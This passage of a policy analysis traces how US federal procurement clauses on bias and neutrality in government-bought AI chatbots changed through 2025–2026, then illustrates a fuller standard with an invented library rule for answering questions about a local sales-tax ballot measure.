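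A revised draft followed on 17 June. A law firm's comparison, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), describes a duty to ensure the model was truthful and neutral, with no mention of commercial efforts. The draft also banned contractors from introducing partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning, reference documents, system prompts or any other setting. The ban covered many of the layers that shape a default, but the draft didn't define that bias. GSA gave contractors some protection in return. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists written notice and time to correct a breach before termination, a cap on the cost of removing a system, and an exemption for trade secrets.

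Many commenters found these protections inadequate. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that raised objections to the draft. BSA, a software industry association, called GSA's implementation of the principles infeasible and wanted to exempt most firms that provide other companies' models. A coalition that included EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warned that if neutrality was left undefined and judged by the government's own benchmarks, officials could press developers to change models to suit an administration's politics. This objection is serious whichever party is in power. An official who dislikes a chatbot's account of a president's record could call it ideological, and the contractor would have no agreed rule to cite in reply.

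GSA's final clause, issued on 28 September 2026, took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that puts accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first when users want facts or analysis. The clause also calls for acknowledging uncertainty.

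Reasonable efforts are easier to judge than neutrality, because an official can examine a contractor's records and ask what a careful company would have done. But the duty covers the contractor's conduct, not the chatbot's answers, so a contractor that tries hard and still delivers a biased chatbot may not be in breach. The change also replaces neutrality with accuracy as the baseline, which doesn't settle questions of value.

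GSA kept its right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause apparently doesn't define. If someone asks when slavery ended in the United States and the chatbot adds that slavery was a grave injustice, the remark is unsolicited, but few people would want to punish the supplier for it. If someone asks for last year's inflation rate and the chatbot adds that greedy companies caused it, the complaint is much stronger. The phrase covers both remarks or neither, depending on what the official applying it considers ideological.

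Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, raised this problem in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). McSherry supports testing models for bias but wants requirements that contractors and the public can understand. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, welcomed the removal of the principles and said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text still left some room for political pressure, but less than before. GSA said it had reduced duplicated work, clarified definitions and made the clause more workable commercially.

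The remedies changed too. GSA may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. If GSA terminates for a breach, the contractor's bill for removing the system can't exceed 25% of the value of the affected order. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. This rule measures bias against the model's earlier behaviour, so a model that was already badly biased complies as long as it gets no worse. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors remain responsible even when they don't control the underlying model. A small firm that resells a chatbot may be able to change the system prompt or switch models, but it can't retrain the model it has.

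The executive order still requires contract terms on both principles. Will reports that GSA can still ask contractors how they test for compliance with the "unbiased AI principles", although its clause no longer lists them. An agency that uses GSA's clause may therefore have to add its own terms. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

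### The Defense Department's 15 days

Three weeks after GSA's clause appeared, the Defense Department returned to the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, told buyers in a memorandum of 20 October 2026 that compliance with the executive order was mandatory. Tenaglia supplied three templates, for choosing which documents to request, inviting bids and writing the contract. Each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase.

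The main addition is a deadline. According to MeriTalk, a contractor that receives written notice of an output that seems to violate the principles must respond within 15 business days. If the contractor then fails to take the required corrective action, the department can use its contractual remedies.

A deadline stops a contractor from ignoring a complaint, but a single output can trigger the procedure, which has no stated tolerance for errors. Suppose a model gives a one-sided answer to one in every 1,000 political questions, and staff ask it 200,000 a year. About 200 answers could then each prompt a notice, even though most testers would call the model excellent. A careful official would look for a pattern before complaining, but another might send all 200 notices. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports the concern that officials could apply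 the broad wording unevenly and deter smaller contractors. A firm with a large legal department can answer many notices more easily than a firm without one.

| Version | Baseline | Tolerance | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Truthful and neutral, with an exception for visible judgments | None stated | None | Termination after time to correct; vendor pays for removal |
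| OMB, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | None stated | Agencies may request the vendor's own results | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a breach |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Truthful and neutral, without the exception | "Commercial efforts" | The government's own, which may stay secret | Suspension; contractor pays for removal after termination |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | Defaults that favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | "Systematic" or "material" bias | Paired and ambiguous prompts, repeated yearly | Time to correct, then withheld payment, suspension or termination |
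| GSA draft, June 2026 | Truthful and neutral, with no partisan bias added at any layer | None stated | The government's own | Termination after notice and time to correct; capped costs |
| GSA clause, September 2026 | Accurate and objective | "Reasonable efforts" | The government's own | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the order |
| Defense Department, October 2026 | As in the executive order | None stated | Vendors' documents and notices about single outputs | Reply within 15 business days, then contract remedies |

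The remedies became more detailed over these fifteen months, but the tolerance for bad answers was never quantified. Officials can end a contract over a breach without having agreed with the supplier how many bad answers count as a breach.

### Ten items for a complete standard

A rule needs more than the five parts of a complaint, because it is written before anyone knows which answer will be disputed. The gaps in the federal texts suggest ten items for it to cover.

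1. **The system and the uses covered.** The rule should name the finished product and the kinds of request it governs. EU law likewise relies on a provider's stated purpose, and OMB's cybersecurity example shows why one rule won't suit every tool.
2. **The goal and its justification.** A rule that calls for neutrality has to say which kind it means. The reason for the choice helps people apply it to cases that nobody foresaw.
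3. **The order of priority.** The Energy Department's chatbot can't both answer the question about coal accurately and avoid disadvantaging a viewpoint. Somebody has to decide in advance that one duty comes first.
4. **What may be overridden, and by whom.** The executive order lets a user prompt a partisan answer. GSA's March draft omitted that exception, but it did stop suppliers from using their own discretionary policies to refuse government requests.
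5. **Behaviour under uncertainty.** Most of the federal texts call for admitting uncertainty. None of them settles how unsure a model must be before it abstains, or which source it should trust when two conflict.
6. **Tolerance.** This means a number of failures, the set of answers it applies to, and a separate limit for the worst kinds.
7. **The test method.** Both parties should know who asks the questions, who scores the answers and by what rule, even if the questions stay secret.
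8. **Disclosure.** The buyer needs the system prompt and the test results, and needs to hear about changes before they happen. Users need to know the rule. Disclosure can't take the place of a goal, as the chatbot with the minimum-wage notice shows.
9. **The remedy.** It should fit the harm and arrive in time to prevent more of it. Termination is a poor response to one clumsy paragraph.
10. **Who revises the rule, and when.** Without this item, whoever dislikes an answer can reinterpret the rule afterwards. OMB's expiry date at least forces somebody to look at the text again.

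### A library's rule for a ballot measure

The following example is invented. A town will vote on Measure K, which would raise its sales tax from 7% to 7.5% for ten years to pay for evening buses. The measure exempts groceries, but a leaflet that many residents have received claims that it taxes them. The town forecasts that the buses would reduce car journeys by 4%. A study that opponents paid for forecasts almost no change. The public library offers its borrowers a chatbot and has put this rule into the supplier's contract:

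| Item | The library's rule |
|---|---|
| System and uses | The chatbot on the library's website and branch computers, with its system prompt, search tool and filters, in English and Spanish, whenever someone asks about a measure on a local ballot |
| Goal and justification | To help borrowers understand a measure and decide for themselves, because residents on every side pay for the library. By default, an answer explains what the measure would do and gives the main argument of each campaign in the official voter guide |
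| Priority | Correct information about how to vote, then other checkable facts, then fair treatment of the campaigns, then the borrower's preferences |
| Overrides | Borrowers may change the length, language and reading level, or ask for one side's case, which the chatbot labels as one side's. Nobody, including the library's director and the town council, may make it recommend a vote |
| Uncertainty | The chatbot takes facts from the measure's text and the county's election website. If forecasts conflict, it gives both and names who paid for them. If it finds no source, it says so and refers the borrower to a librarian |
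| Tolerance | Of 400 test answers, at most 28 may treat the campaigns unfairly, at most 4 may contain a factual error, and none may recommend a vote. An answer is unfair if it omits a campaign's main argument or gives one campaign more than twice the other's words |
| Test | An independent tester asks 400 questions about 20 measures, in the voices of supporters, opponents and undecided voters. Half the questions are new to the supplier. A supporter and an opponent check a sample of the scores |
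| Disclosure | The library publishes the rule, the system prompt and the results. The supplier gives 14 days' notice of any change to the model or its instructions |
| Remedy | The supplier replies to a complaint within 2 business days and corrects a confirmed fault within 5. Until then the chatbot answers ballot questions only with the official guide. The library may withhold a tenth of the monthly fee after a failed test and end the contract after two |
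| Revision | The library's board reviews the rule in public every January. It makes no changes between a measure's qualifying for the ballot and the vote, except to correct mistakes |

The tolerance of 28 is based on the goal that at least 90% of answers treat the campaigns fairly. It is the largest number of failures in 400 that keeps the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate above 90%. Putting the count in the contract saves the two parties from arguing about statistics after a bad result.

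If none of the 400 test answers recommends a vote, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, 2,000 real conversations would include about 15 recommendations, so the library also needs to check borrowers' complaints.

The Defense Department's deadline of fifteen business days, or three weeks, would be too long for the library. A borrower who reported a false answer two weeks before the vote might not get a reply until after it, so the library's deadlines are shorter.

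Using the voter guide to define the sides makes the rule easy to apply, but it leaves out residents whose opinion has no campaign. Someone who wants the buses to run at weekends as well may never see that idea in an answer. The board could add positions that get a certain number of signatures, though this would make answers longer.

### Two answers judged by the rule

A borrower writes that they have heard Measure K taxes groceries, and asks whether they should vote for it. One possible answer is:

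> Measure K is a controversial proposal. Some residents say it would tax groceries, while others disagree. Supporters believe better buses would help the community, and opponents worry about the cost. Both sides make good points, so the right choice depends on your values.

Another is:

> Measure K exempts groceries. It would raise the sales tax on other goods from 7% to 7.5% for ten years to pay for evening buses. Supporters say the buses would let people without cars work late shifts. Opponents say the tax would fall hardest on people with low incomes, and that parking charges would be fairer. The town forecasts 4% fewer car journeys, while a study that opponents paid for forecasts almost no change.

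The answer that calls the measure controversial has an even tone, mentions both campaigns and recommends nothing, so it would pass a test that only counted one-sided answers. But it fails the library's rule, which puts checkable facts before fair treatment. Whether Measure K taxes groceries is a checkable fact, and the chatbot presented a false claim about it as one of two opinions. The chatbot also didn't explain what the measure would do, and its sentences were too vague for either campaign to recognise its main argument in them.

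The answer that corrects the leaflet passes. Opponents of the measure might object that it begins by contradicting their side, but the priority rule allows this because the borrower asked about groceries. Supporters might object that, leaving out the forecasts, opponents get 23 words and they get only 12. That is just within the two-to-one limit and acceptable in one short answer. But if opponents got nearly twice the space in most of the 400 answers, the chatbot would be slanted even though every answer could pass, so the board would be wise to add a limit across all the answers at its next review.

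The federal texts are less useful for judging these answers. Under the Energy Department's clause, a supplier could defend the vague answer because it disadvantages no viewpoint, and an opponent could object that the accurate answer disadvantages one. Under GSA's final clause, neither answer alone would show whether the supplier had made reasonable efforts. Under the Defense Department's procedure, an official could send the supplier a notice that the vague answer failed to seek the truth, and the supplier would have 15 business days to reply, when it could argue that the answer was neutral.
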